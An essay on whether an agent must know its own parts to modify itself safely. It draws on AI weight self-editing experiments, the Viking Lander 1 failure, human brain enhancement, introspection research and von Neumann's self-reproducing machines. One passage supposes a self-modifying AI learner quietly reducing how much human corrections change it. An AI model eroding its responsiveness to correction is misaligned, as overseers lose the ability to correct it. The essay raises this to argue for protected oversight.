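# Self-Knowledge as a Precondition for Safe Self-Modification

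## What the claim says and what it assumes

Self-modification is a lasting change that a system makes to its own rules, code, weights or goals. A program modifies itself when it rewrites part of its source file and then runs the new version. So does a language model when it overwrites some of its own weights, the numbers that training normally sets and that determine how a neural network behaves. Typing a sum into a calculator changes its state but not the rules that turn inputs into outputs, so the calculator has not modified itself.

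The claim is that any agent able to modify itself can do so safely only if it knows which parts it is altering and what those parts do. Engineers have long held a version of it. *Autonomic Attributes and the Grand Challenge* (2004), a book chapter on IBM's programme for computers that configure and repair themselves, lists it as a requirement that such a system "know and understand itself", including detailed knowledge of its components, their current status and their connections to other systems. The programme's namesake is an awkward case for this requirement. IBM borrowed the name from the autonomic nervous system, which keeps heartbeat and digestion within bounds without the person being aware of it. Regulation is therefore possible without self-knowledge, but safe redesign without it is a different and harder problem.

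### An agent made of alterable parts

The problem does not arise in many formal theories of rational action, because they place the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates this with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold the whole game in his head, and nothing in the game can reach his brain, so he can treat himself as indivisible. Emmy lives inside the environment she acts on. She is smaller than it, so she cannot store an accurate and detailed model of the whole. She is also made of the same stuff as the rest of it, with parts she can rearrange, so she can improve or injure herself. Demski and Garrabrant ask how Emmy can be sure that she changes herself only in ways that help, and how she can avoid altering her original goals in ways she would not want. They treat both questions as open problems.

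A more mathematical treatment, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), models an agent whose every action also selects its next policy (its rule for choosing actions) or its next utility function (its measure of how good an outcome is). This agent replaces the whole policy or utility function at once. Real agents mostly change only parts, so it matters which parts they change.

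A *self-model* is a system's internal representation of its own parts, how they work, and what changing them would do. *Introspection* means learning about one's own states from within, by a route that an outside observer lacks. Introspection is only one way to build a self-model, though people often conflate the two. An agent could also read its own source code as a stranger would, or study a manual that its makers wrote. So the evidence that human introspection often errs does not settle whether an agent could have a good self-model. A *vital part* is a component whose loss disables the agent, changes its goals, or removes its ability to notice and repair errors.

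### The argument in premises

With those terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Some of the agent's parts are vital.
2. Whether a change does harm depends on what the altered part does.
3. An agent that cannot tell its parts apart will, if it makes enough changes, sometimes alter a vital one.
4. Some damage removes the ability to notice damage or to undo it.

Therefore an agent that keeps changing itself without telling its parts apart will eventually harm itself in a way it cannot repair. The worse its self-knowledge, the fewer changes it can make at a given level of risk.

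Premise 1 is hard to deny for any agent that can break. Premise 3 is probabilistic, and its force depends on how common vital parts are and how many changes the agent makes. The risk is small for an agent that edits itself only twice. Premise 4 turns ordinary mistakes into a safety problem, because without it the agent could change things at random, see what broke and undo the change.

The loss of Viking Lander 1 illustrates premise 4. By 1982 the lander had been on Mars for six years. After one of its two radio receivers failed, every command had to come through the other, which was permanently connected to the high-gain antenna. Mudgway (1983) explains in *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* that communication in both directions then depended on a stored program that kept this antenna pointed at Earth. The batteries were also losing capacity,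 so the engineers adopted a new charging strategy and sent new instructions. After one of these transmissions, the lander went silent. NASA dates the loss to 11 November 1982 and attributes it to a faulty command. For four months the team tried to switch on the transmitter, recharge the batteries and re-point the antenna. According to *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), an announcement from JPL, which ran the mission, they based their commands on detailed studies of what might have failed. The team knew the lander about as well as anyone could, but this knowledge no longer helped because any correction had to arrive through an antenna that might not be facing Earth.

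The lander also complicates premise 1. While both receivers worked, an engineer could have correctly left the pointing program off a list of parts needed for receiving commands. After one receiver failed, the same list would have been wrong. Whether a part is vital depends on the condition of the others, so a self-model can go out of date without anyone making a mistake.

The premises show that something has to separate harmful changes from harmless ones before they become permanent, but not that it must be the agent's knowledge of itself. It could be a proof that the change is good, as in the Gödel machine, a theoretical design for a self-rewriting program. It could also be a trial on a copy, or the judgement of an engineer who understands the agent better than the agent does. The strong form of the claim, that self-knowledge is necessary, needs an extra premise ruling out these substitutes.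 The weaker form needs only that every substitute has an error rate, and that this rate limits how far the agent can safely modify itself.

### Where a part is, what it does, and what else will change

"Knowing a part" covers three kinds of knowledge, which can occur separately. The first is location, meaning which file, network layer or patch of tissue is involved. Finding the component responsible for a given behaviour or fault is called *localisation*. The second is function, meaning what the component does. The third is consequence, meaning what altering the component will change elsewhere.

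An agent can know exactly where its parts are and almost nothing about what they do. In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) let a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, edit its own weights. The model received a catalogue of 318 tables of weights, with the name and shape of each, and could see averages, norms and a sample of the values for any table it picked. It could specify exactly where to make an edit, but it chose tables by their position in the catalogue rather than by their function. When the catalogue listed the tables by layer, 62% of the model's usable edits went to the first layer. When the order was random, the edits were spread roughly evenly across the layers.

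The Viking engineers were in nearly the opposite position. They knew where the battery instructions were and what they were for, but the trouble appeared in the radio link. Consequence is the hardest of the three to know, because it depends on how the altered part affects everything else and on the size of the change, so weakening a part slightly may not show what deleting it would do.

### Koch's framework: how deep a change goes, and whether the system sees it

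Even a system with a good self-model may not use it. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) offers distinctions for describing such cases in both brains and machines. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. This report uses it to separate questions that are easy to confuse.

Koch divides a system's organisation into rules, which govern how it behaves; mechanisms, which change the rules; and criteria, or *evaluators*, which determine whether a change stays. This can be written as R(t+1) = M(R(t), N, W), where the mechanism M produces the new rule from the old rule R, the evaluator N and the state of the world W. In neural network training, the weights are the rules, the optimiser (the program that adjusts the weights to reduce error) is the mechanism, and the loss function that measures the error is the evaluator.

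The *depth* of a self-modification is the deepest of these that it reaches. At the shallowest level, a system acts without changing its organisation. A change to a local rule, such as a stronger association between a bell and food, is deeper, and a change to a control rule or to the mechanism of change is deeper still. Koch illustrates the difference with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a rule they must work out from feedback. Placing a card is an action. "Sort by colour" is a rule that governs many such actions, and the habit of dropping a rule after repeated failure governs the choice of rules. At the deepest level, a system revises the evaluator, and Koch finds no uncontroversial example of a present-day artificial system doing so.

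Depth matters for safety because a deep change affects all later changes. An agent that alters a local rule may lose a skill, but one that alters the mechanism for revising rules may lose the ability to detect or correct later errors, as in premise 4. Changing the evaluator is odder, because the old evaluator, or some further one, has to approve the new one, which then judges everything, including whether adopting it was a mistake. Koch concludes that any guarantee about self-modification holds only relative to some standard that stays fixed while the judgement is made.

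A change is *blind* if the system chooses it without using any representation of the altered part, and *reflexive* if the system chooses it partly because of how it represents that part. A change of any depth can be blind. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds within one family of models. The mid-sized models broke themselves by adding random noise to their weights, while the largest edited its weights along a direction that it had measured in its own internal activity.

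A change is reflexive only if the representation influences the choice of change. In the experiments of Ling and colleagues, the small model attached explanations to its edits, but many were empty or described some other block of weights, and one was a sentence about the price of a chair. An edit with such an explanation is as blind as one without it. Koch also separates representation from control. A person with a complete wiring diagram of their own brain could not use it to adjust a particular synapse, and an optimiser adjusts millions of weights while representing nothing about what they do. The claim is that safe self-modification requires representation and control at the same time and in the same place.

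Whether a system modifies itself depends on where one draws its boundary. A language model that a company retrains does not modify itself, but a system consisting of the model, the optimiser and whatever triggers the training might. Similarly, Viking Lander 1 was changed from outside if the system is the lander alone, but if the system includes the ground team, it changed itself and lost the lander. Koch insists that anyone who attributes self-modification must state the boundary, and adds that widening it changes which system is being described without making the original, smaller one any more capable.

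If the system's boundary includes the engineers and their test equipment, their knowledge counts as self-knowledge, and the claim becomes nearly impossible to refute. If the boundary includes only the model, it takes just one case of a competent engineer safely modifying a model that lacks self-knowledge to refute the strong form of the claim. The fair test is to keep the boundary fixed and check who or what, inside or outside it, knew which part was changing.

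Koch's comparison of humans and machines leads to what he calls the *crossed-opacities* hypothesis. People can describe their goals, commitments and strategies in some detail, if not always accurately, but have almost no access to the neural machinery underneath. Machines might have the reverse, with good access to their own low-level workings and poor access to the standards by which they judge. Koch states the machine half only conditionally. With present systems, the designer can usually read the weights and code, but that doesn't give the machine access to itself. To mirror the human case, a machine would have to represent its own low-level operations and use that representation to change them.

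### A worked illustration

The numbers below are invented and only illustrate the tradeoff between self-knowledge and testing. An agent has 1,000 parts, 50 of them vital, and any edit to a vital part is fatal. It makes 20 independent edits, each to a part picked at random.

Suppose an agent has 1,000 parts, 50 of them vital, and makes 20 edits, each to a part chosen at random. Without a self-model, each edit has a 95% chance of missing the vital parts, so the agent survives all 20 with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36. If it has a self-model that correctly flags 45 of the 50 vital parts, and it avoids those, it chooses from the remaining 955 parts, 5 of which are vital. It then survives with probability (950/955)^20, or about 0.90. If it has no self-model but first tries each edit on a copy, with a test that catches 90% of harmful edits, the chance that an edit is harmful and passes the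 test is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.005. Its probability of survival is again about 0.90. With both the self-model and the test, it is about 0.99.

| Safeguard | Fatal risk per edit | Survival after 20 edits | Edits the agent can make with survival at 90% or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.36 | 2 |
| Map flagging 45 of 50 vital parts | 0.52% | 0.90 | 20 |
| Test catching 90% of harmful edits | 0.5% | 0.90 | 21 |
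| Both | 0.052% | 0.99 | 201 |

The last column shows how errors in self-knowledge limit how far an agent can modify itself. An agent whose map of itself has a 10% gap can make about ten times as many edits for the same risk, but any more would exceed the risk budget. Such a map therefore doesn't make self-modification safe or unsafe in itself.

On these figures a test is as good as a map, and the strong form of the claim looks false. But the bottom row depends on errors in the map and the test being unrelated, and they may well be related. Suppose the 5 vital parts missing from the map are also the 5 whose damage the test cannot detect. Then adding the test to the map leaves survival at 0.90. This is plausible, because someone who does not know that a part matters for an ability will neither flag the part nor think to test the ability.

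The illustration is also crude in treating every edit to a vital part as fatal. Ling and colleagues measured what single random edits do to a small, real network. They applied each of 352 edits alone to the original model and scored the result on 128 questions from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Most of the edited models scored within the range that the unedited model covers by chance, but 78 scored below it and 24 above. The range excludes the top and bottom 5% of the unedited model's runs, so edits with no effect would have put about 18 on each side. The excess of harmful edits is therefore large and the excess of helpful ones slight. The worst damage came from edits that changed tens of thousands of weights or more. In a trained network, the harm seems to depend more on how much is changed at once than on whether an edit hits a fixed set of vital parts, like the illustration's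 50 out of 1,000.

### When can a test replace self-knowledge, and what do tests miss?

The same experiments support testing. The small model understood little of what it was doing, but a fixed outer program tried each edit on a copy and kept it only if the copy answered more practice questions correctly. Under the best settings, this raised the model's accuracy on GSM8K from 11.8% to 62.2%. Ling and colleagues then replaced the model's choices with a random sampler and kept the testing. In the setting used for this comparison, the best randomly edited model scored 32.8% on GSM8K and the best self-edited one 31.9%, so selection accounted for nearly all of the improvement. On MATH500, a harder set of problems, random search with the same budget found no improvement while self-editing reached 17.3%. The model's choices apparently helped there, though random search reached 13.6% with about 70%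 more attempts.

These results depended on conditions that don't hold for every agent. The experimenters could easily copy the system and throw a bad copy away, which nobody can do with a brain. The harm they cared about showed up as wrong answers within minutes or hours. And the model could not edit the program that did the testing.

Even so, many harmful edits pass the tests. In one setting, the outer program compared scores on two batches of 32 questions and accepted an edit for a gain of one correct answer. Of the rounds in which the program kept an edit, more than 40% left the model worse on questions not used for selection. With batches of 128 and a required gain of three answers, a third of such rounds on the harder problems still left the model worse. Larger tests reduce this kind of error but require more work, because the agent has to run every question for every edit it considers.

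A larger test does not reduce other errors. Two parts may back each other up, as the lander's two receivers did. If either one is removed, every test still passes, but if the other is removed a month later, the agent is lost. A test of single edits cannot flag the first removal as dangerous, whereas an agent that knew what the parts were for would see the problem at once. A test also covers only what its author thought to measure.

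Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026) make a related point, directly relevant to premise 4, in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*. Behavioural tests certify how a system acts now, but not that it will still respond to correction after it has edited itself. For example, a learner that takes in both task rewards and human corrections might gradually reduce the weight it gives to corrections. It would continue to perform well, and perhaps improve, while each correction changed its behaviour less.

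Wang and colleagues have only weak evidence for this so far. In a synthetic classification task, they compared a learner that stopped training at a fixed budget with one that continued past it. Accuracy hardly differed (0.917 against 0.915), but the benefit from a fixed amount of corrective training fell by about 12%, from 0.0050 to 0.0044. Both benefits were tiny, and their margins of error were several times larger than the gap between them. Neither learner edited its own learning rule. Wang and colleagues call it a toy study, and it shows at most that accuracy and the benefit from correction can change separately. The logical point doesn't depend on the study, since a performance test doesn't measure how a system responds to correction. They propose a second test that applies a small standard correction to the edited copy and measures how much the copy changes.

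A second test does not help if the agent can rewrite it. Wang and colleagues therefore argue that the gate that approves changes must be beyond the agent's reach or subject to the same protection it enforces. This makes the testing apparatus one of the vital parts that the premises refer to. An agent that relies on tests instead of self-knowledge still needs to know where the tester is within itself, unless someone else has already prevented the agent from changing it.

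## A person who alters their own brain

A person who altered their own brain would have to judge the result with the altered brain. They would have no copy to experiment on and no earlier version to restore. People already change their brains in modest ways with drugs, and surgeons implant electrodes to treat disease. The debate over self-editing is mostly about larger changes, such as enlarging the frontal cortex or removing the capacity for boredom.

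### Parts that evolved to fit one another

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his writing on the risks of AI, gave an early version of the warning in *Algernon's Law* (1996). The law, named after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, holds that "any simple major enhancement to human intelligence is a net evolutionary disadvantage". If a single mutation could make people much cleverer without any drawback, it would probably have occurred and spread by now. So any simple change with that effect must have a drawback, at least for survival and reproduction. Yudkowsky expected the drawback to be mostly a loss of other abilities, because a brain region stimulated to grow takes neurons from its neighbours. He saw no way to predict which abilities would suffer, and proposed testing the procedure on chimpanzees for a year before trying it on people.

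By 2009 he had moved from the drawbacks of a single change to the way changes combine. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are now, so altering one part changes the conditions under which all the others work. The first change may succeed because the brain tolerates some departure from normal. Each later change starts from a brain that has already departed from normal, and by the sixth there may be no tolerance left. If someone has shown only that each of six changes is harmless when made alone, they have not tested any of the 57 possible combinations of two or more.

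His main example is Williams syndrome, which results from a deletion on chromosome 7. Children with the syndrome are extremely sociable, show little fear of strangers and often speak early and fluently, though some never learn basic arithmetic. The anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggests that the back of their cortex is reduced while the frontal lobes are spared, so frontal signals, including some social emotions, have too much influence. If he is right, an intact part of the brain can change a person's character because the parts around it are reduced. But the children may also talk well because talking is the one skill they get to practise, and linguists who study their fluent speech closely find grammatical errors in it. The syndrome also affects a developing brain, so it is poor evidence about how often a deliberate change to an adult brain would go wrong.

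Yudkowsky thought some risks were worse than death. Some kinds of madness might take a long time to appear, so even a person who could test a change on a copy of themselves might approve it too early. A person's goals might also shift gradually without the person noticing, because each version of the person would judge the next change by standards that the previous change had already altered.

Frustration is an example of a part of the mind that looks like a nuisance but may be vital. In the 1996 essay, Yudkowsky considered how to remove the feelings that stop people from working on one task for years. He thought boredom and burnout could probably go without much loss. Frustration worried him more because it also prompts people to try something else. He compared a person without it to the digger wasp *Sphex*, which drags a paralysed cricket to the edge of its burrow and goes in to inspect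 before pulling the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp drags it back and inspects again. One wasp did this forty times. The link between frustration and inventive thinking is Yudkowsky's hypothesis, not an established finding. If it holds, a person who silenced frustration to work harder would lose one of the signals that a plan is failing, including a plan for further self-improvement.

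### When is an enhancement plausible?

Algernon's Law has exceptions. Its author wrote that it "can be outwitted, but it can't be outwitted by accident". In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) tried to identify the exceptions. They ask why, if a proposed enhancement would be an improvement, we have not already evolved to be that way. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge, and they accept three kinds of answer.

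One is that the *trade-offs have changed*. The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass and uses about 20% of its energy. A hungrier brain could have been fatal when food was scarce, but someone with plenty of food can supply the extra calories with almost no trouble. A drug that gave people more mental energy and a bigger appetite would therefore pass, but one that let them sleep less might not, because sleep does more than save energy and nobody fully understands what else it does.

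*Value discordance* means that people want things that evolution did not select for, such as contraception. Bostrom and Sandberg also imagine a drug that makes people more compassionate. Evolution could probably have produced a similar substance in the body, so extra compassion presumably had drawbacks for our ancestors, such as sparing enemies who would come back or helping others more than they would repay. A person may want exactly these effects. If nobody can plausibly explain how the change would have reduced survival or reproduction, Bostrom and Sandberg take that as a warning that it has an important effect that nobody understands.

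The remaining answer is an *evolutionary restriction*, where the trait would have helped but evolution could not produce it. For example, cells cannot make tooth enamel out of diamond. The appendix may be stuck at its present size because a smaller one gets infected more easily, even though having none might be better. Other helpful traits have not had time to spread. Bostrom and Sandberg estimate that a mutation that raises fitness by 0.1% needs about 230,000 years to spread from 0.01% of a population to half of it.

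The updated version, *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021), compares the approach to Chesterton's fence. In G. K. Chesterton's parable, a reformer wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. A wiser reformer tells him to find out why it is there, and may let him remove it once he knows.

This is an unusual kind of self-knowledge. It concerns what a trait is for, it applies to the whole species, and a person can get it from a library without introspection or any knowledge of their own wiring. It also isn't strictly necessary. Bostrom and Sandberg allow that a long record of safe use, or good results in animals, can justify an intervention whose evolutionary background is obscure, though they would then proceed with great caution. They regard their questions as a complement to clinical trials, useful for choosing what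 to test and for identifying possible slow or subtle harms that a trial would miss. So evolutionary reasoning and trials can provide some of the assurance of safety that, under the strong form of the claim, only self-knowledge can provide.

Neither can show a person what they value, though, and the argument from value discordance depends on the person knowing that and being able to tell, after the change, whether they got what they wanted.

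### How well do people know why they choose?

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects evidence that people often cannot say what caused their own judgements. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and picked the best. They chose the pair on the far right nearly four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason, and almost everyone denied it when the interviewers suggested it.

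They also retold an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and Maier asked people to tie them together. When someone was stuck, he walked past and casually set a cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, the person typically tied a weight to a cord, swung it like a pendulum and caught it. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint afterwards, even under persistent questioning. Maier first gave some people a useless hint by twirling a weight on a cord. All of them credited it and denied that the real hint had helped.

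People can be wrong about causes and still have some private access to them. Nisbett and another colleague, Nancy Bellows, tested for such access by comparing people with outsiders. Participants read a job applicant's file in which the experimenters varied five details, such as whether she was attractive or had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated her on four qualities and then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. A separate group of observers guessed, without seeing the file, how such details would influence someone. The table gives correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

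| Quality rated | Participants' reports and the true influences | Participants' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy towards clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

Participants were accurate about intelligence and very inaccurate about the rest, and in every case they agreed closely with people who had no access to their minds. Nisbett and Wilson infer that both groups drew on the same common beliefs about what influences whom. These beliefs happen to be right about intelligence. By this standard, a correct report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

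Nisbett and Wilson state several limits to their conclusion. They picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, although they were no better than their participants at predicting what would matter. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. The studies do not rule out that people could report accurately under other conditions, for example if someone trained them and interrupted them in mid-thought. Nisbett and Wilson also accept that people know a great deal about themselves that others don't, such as what they are attending to, feeling and planning. They deny only that people can observe the processes that produce these things.

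In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, a reply to two critics, Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) called the legacy of *Telling More Than We Can Know* mixed, because researchers cited it constantly but no experimental programme carried it on. They had tried to start one the year before. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

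Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting every later sign of suspicion raised the figure to no higher than 26%. The similarity of the two faces did not affect the detection rate. Participants' explanations for choices they had not made were as detailed, emotional and confident as their explanations for choices they had made. Some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, so a trace of the original decision sometimes survived.

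The Lund researchers later found the same effect with tastes and smells. People noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even when the two samples were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. Knowing about the trick doesn't seem to help much. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2018) found that warned participants noticed swaps sooner but not more often.

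The participants may have noticed more swaps than they reported. When other researchers measured people's pupils during such an experiment, the pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not the person reported a swap. The rate of reporting also depended heavily on the design of the experiment. The researchers concluded that people do detect the swaps but hesitate to report them. Johansson had earlier told the BPS Research Digest, a psychology news service, that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out such reluctance. But someone too polite to object during the task may also be too polite to admit it in an interview afterwards. Pupils can also widen without the person knowing why. If people consciously notice the swaps and keep quiet, they know themselves better than the 13% suggests, but if only their pupils respond, the brain holds information that the person deciding what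 to change can't access.

### From a wrong reason to a wrong edit

None of these experiments asked anyone about their brain. A shopper who credits the knit of a stocking is mistaken about a cause, while a person who misjudges which brain region produces their bad temper is mistaken about a location. Introspection offers no information about location, since nobody can feel their amygdala at work. This fits Koch's contrast between people's fair access to their goals and their very poor access to the underlying machinery. Knowledge of brain regions comes from scans, dissections and injured patients, and a surgeon can have it as easily as the brain's owner. Yudkowsky accordingly preferred locating emotions with arrays of electrodes to asking people to summon a feeling, reasoning that "emotions are subjective, neuroanatomy is not".

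The experiments bear on how a person altering their own brain would decide what needs changing and judge afterwards whether the change worked. They do not show that the person would cut in the wrong place.

Insomnia illustrates the first step. According to Nisbett and Wilson, insomniacs tended to blame stress or chronic anxiety and to overlook smaller causes such as an overheated bedroom or a cigarette before bed. An insomniac who could edit their own brain might reduce their anxiety with perfect anatomical accuracy when they needed to cool their bedroom instead.

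The same research covers the second step. Michael Storms and Nisbett gave insomniacs a dummy pill and told some of them that it would cause alertness and a racing heart. They expected this group to blame the pill for their restlessness, worry less about it and fall asleep sooner. The group reported falling asleep 28% faster. When asked why, they mentioned a successful exam or a quarrel that was blowing over, and insisted that they had forgotten about the pill. Participants estimated their own sleep times, so the size of the effect is doubtful. But they had taken a pill to change their sleep, believed that their sleep had changed, and did not credit the pill.

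An experiment by George Goethals and Richard Reckman comes closest to Yudkowsky's fear of unnoticed changes in goals. They recorded high-school students' opinions on 30 social issues, including whether to bus children between districts to integrate schools. A week or two later the students discussed busing in small groups, each with a persuasive student whom the researchers had briefed to argue against the group's view. Most of the students who had favoured busing opposed it afterwards. The researchers then asked everyone to recall their original opinion, warning that they would check the answers. The students who had changed sides remembered having opposed busing all along, and no student reported that the discussion had changed their mind. Students who had not joined such a discussion recalled their original opinions accurately.

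If an afternoon's conversation can do this, a surgical change to a person's emotions presumably could too, and the person's own sense of continuity would be worthless as a check. The researchers detected the shift with a questionnaire that the students had filled in beforehand. A person planning to edit their brain could also fill one in and ask friends to watch for changes. The record would replace self-knowledge where it fails, but it would cover only the questions someone had thought to ask, and it would help only if the edited person still cared about the answers.

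### Robustness, modularity and the mind's own safeguards

Yudkowsky's picture of a brain that breaks when anyone improves it has met several objections. Biologists regard robustness as a basic property of living things, and brains can adapt. Patients relearn skills after severe injuries, and unused regions take on new functions. If someone enlarged their frontal cortex slightly and waited a few years, the rest of the brain might adjust through plasticity, and they could then enlarge it again. In that case, nobody would need to know how the brain's parts depend on one another.

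Yudkowsky answers that evolution makes brains robust only to the kinds of disturbance they faced as they evolved. Brains have always had to cope with losing neurons, but never with a designed upgrade. Robustness also makes brains harder to edit, since a system that corrects accidental imbalances will tend to correct deliberate ones. But brains did not evolve to read, either. Writing is only a few thousand years old, and the brain handles it largely with machinery that evolved for speech. Hundreds of millions of people change their brains by learning to read as children, knowing nothing about the regions involved, and it rarely harms them. The claim is therefore false if it covers ordinary learning, and plausible only if it is limited to changes that bypass the brain's usual ways of changing itself.

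Another objection is that bodies are more modular than the argument allows. Surgeons can transplant a kidney without redesigning the rest of the patient. Yudkowsky himself thought the brain could be very modular, especially in its older functions. He wrote that emotions often have identifiable locations, whereas the newer abilities used in reasoning are spread over the cortex. But the emotions, though easier to find, are also some of the riskiest parts to alter. He described them as a central dispatching unit for the rest of the mind, and thought re-engineering them would take more skill than raising intelligence.

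Some enhancements might avoid the problem of fit by changing every part of the brain at once. Speeding up all the parts in the same proportion, for example, would preserve their relations to one another but change their relation to the world. The brain judges time partly by the firing of its own neurons, and it learns by linking events that occur close together, so a uniformly faster brain might have to relearn which events belong together.

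People's approval of changes in their own goals proves little, because it comes from the new goals. Such changes happen to everyone, which may also make them seem less alarming than Yudkowsky suggests, and most adults are glad they no longer want what they wanted at fifteen. But a person who deleted their own empathy might be equally content, and a person who deleted their intelligence would be unable to regret it. Growing up differs from these cases because people mostly accept each step as they take it, though the students in the busing experiment show that even this is not guaranteed.

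People disagree most sharply over whether anyone should open up the brain at all. In an online debate, one participant argued that the mind already has a system for changing itself, which millions of years of evolution have debugged, and that bypassing its safeguards would be foolish. On this view, people need a better idea of what to change, and those who call for brain surgery are like computer owners who reach for a screwdriver before they have tried typing anything. Opponents replied that no amount of reflection can achieve some goals. For example, a person whose brain ran as a computer simulation might want to multiply numbers on an ordinary processor instead of through simulated neurons, and no habit of thought could rewire the simulation to allow it.

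Both sides have a point. Changing oneself by reflection is safe largely because its reach is limited. Someone who talks themselves out of a prejudice leaves the mechanisms of learning and feeling intact, and can be talked back into it. But reflection relies on the same reports about causes that Nisbett and Wilson found unreliable. The advocate of reflection seemed aware of this. He said that if people insisted on hacking the brain, they should start with a debugger that showed which beliefs and assumptions were at work in a decision as it happened, and that this would be valuable even if nobody edited anything. In 1996, Yudkowsky had similarly wanted an off switch for rationalisation or, failing that, an indicator light to show when it was happening. He expected this to do as much for human intelligence as all his other proposals together.

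### Minsky's case for not knowing

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, would have been wary of such instruments. In *The Society of Mind* (1986) he describes the mind as a large collection of simple agents and argues that poor insight into ourselves protects us. If people could directly control their pleasure systems, they could have the pleasure of success without succeeding at anything, and would have little reason to do anything else. He thinks the mind keeps its agents from directly controlling one another for similar reasons. To stay awake over a problem, he would imagine a rival about to solve it, and the anger kept him going. If the part of him that wanted to work could have switched off sleep, it would have worn out his body. He also observes that a person can reverse an ordinary change of mind if it turns out badly, but that after a change of ideals, nothing may be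 left to make the person change back.

This is a serious difficulty for the view that more self-knowledge is always safer. It is less serious for the claim that self-knowledge is *necessary*, since something necessary may also be dangerous. Minsky's danger also depends on control, and a neuroscientist can know exactly where the brain's pleasure circuits are without being able to control her own.

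Rats in brain-stimulation experiments have control without knowledge. As Yudkowsky recounts the experiments, rats that can stimulate a pleasure centre by pressing a lever will press it until they starve, ignoring the food beside them. Their ignorance of their own brains does not protect them once someone else has installed the wire. He also describes another site that produces something like the satisfaction of a full stomach. A rat wired there presses the lever, leans back for about ten seconds and presses again, and it does not starve. The lever is the same in both cases, so the rat's survival depends on whether the person who placed the wire knew which site was which.

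## Programs that contain a complete description of themselves

People cannot inspect the wiring of their own brains, but a program can contain a complete and correct description of its own code. This may seem impossible, because a full description of a machine should take up at least as much room as the machine, so a machine containing its own description would have to be larger than itself. The description would also have to include a description of itself, and so on without end. If this reasoning were right, no agent could have complete self-knowledge.

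The mathematician John von Neumann encountered the argument in the late 1940s, when he asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself. *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed after von Neumann's death, gives the sizes of a machine made of cells on a grid and of its description. If the machine fits in a rectangle of α by β cells, a list of its cells' states takes up at least 2αβ + 12 cells. A machine filling a 100-by-100 square has 10,000 cells and would need at least 20,012 for its description.

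### A machine that builds a copy of itself

Von Neumann's solution was to attach the description to the machine as a tape, and to leave the tape out of what it describes. In the simplest version, the machine floats among an unlimited supply of spare parts. It has three components:

- The *constructor*, A, reads a tape describing any machine X and builds X, using up the tape as it goes.
- The *copier*, B, turns one tape into two identical tapes without interpreting what is on them.
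- The *controller*, C, switches the other two on and off.

Here tape(X) means the tape that describes X. The controller first has the copier make two copies of tape(X), then has the constructor build X from one of them. Finally, it attaches the other copy to X and releases them. If X is A + B + C, then the machine A + B + C with tape(A + B + C) attached produces an exact copy of itself, including the tape.

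This is not circular, because von Neumann specified A, B and C to work for any X before choosing a particular one. The endless series of descriptions never starts, because the offspring receives a copy of the tape, so the tape needs no description of its own. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* identifies this double use of the tape, as data to copy and as instructions to carry out, as the key to avoiding the paradox of self-reference.

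Von Neumann's machine copies itself from a description on a tape, so it has a self-model but does not introspect. He gave a practical reason for not having the machine examine itself directly. To find out what state a cell is in, the copier has to stimulate it and observe the reaction, and in a working machine the stimulus might set off other parts and change the thing under examination. The tape avoids this problem because it stays still while the copier reads it. He also thought it very likely that a general method of copying machines without a description would run into logical paradoxes.

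In the grid version of his machine, von Neumann also kept the offspring inactive during construction, because finished parts that were already running could interfere with work on the rest. *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (Pesavento, 1995) explains that the constructor reads the description, builds the new machine, and only then starts it with a signal.

The tape is complete in a limited sense. Von Neumann preferred that it list the steps for building the machine, so it is closer to a recipe than to an account of what each part is for. He also took the elementary parts as given, and admitted that by doing so he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", perhaps the more important half. His machine can therefore reproduce perfectly without representing the function of any of its parts.

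### What happens when a part breaks

If the tape also describes an extra device D, which plays no role in reproduction, the offspring will have D as well. Von Neumann considered what would happen if one element of such a machine changed at random.

| Where the change falls | Effect on the machine | Effect on its offspring |
|---|---|---|
| Constructor, copier or controller | It usually cannot reproduce properly | Usually none that work |
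| The tape's description of constructor, copier or controller | It still works and reproduces | They are sterile |
| The tape's description of D | It still works and reproduces | They are fertile and have an altered D, which they pass on |

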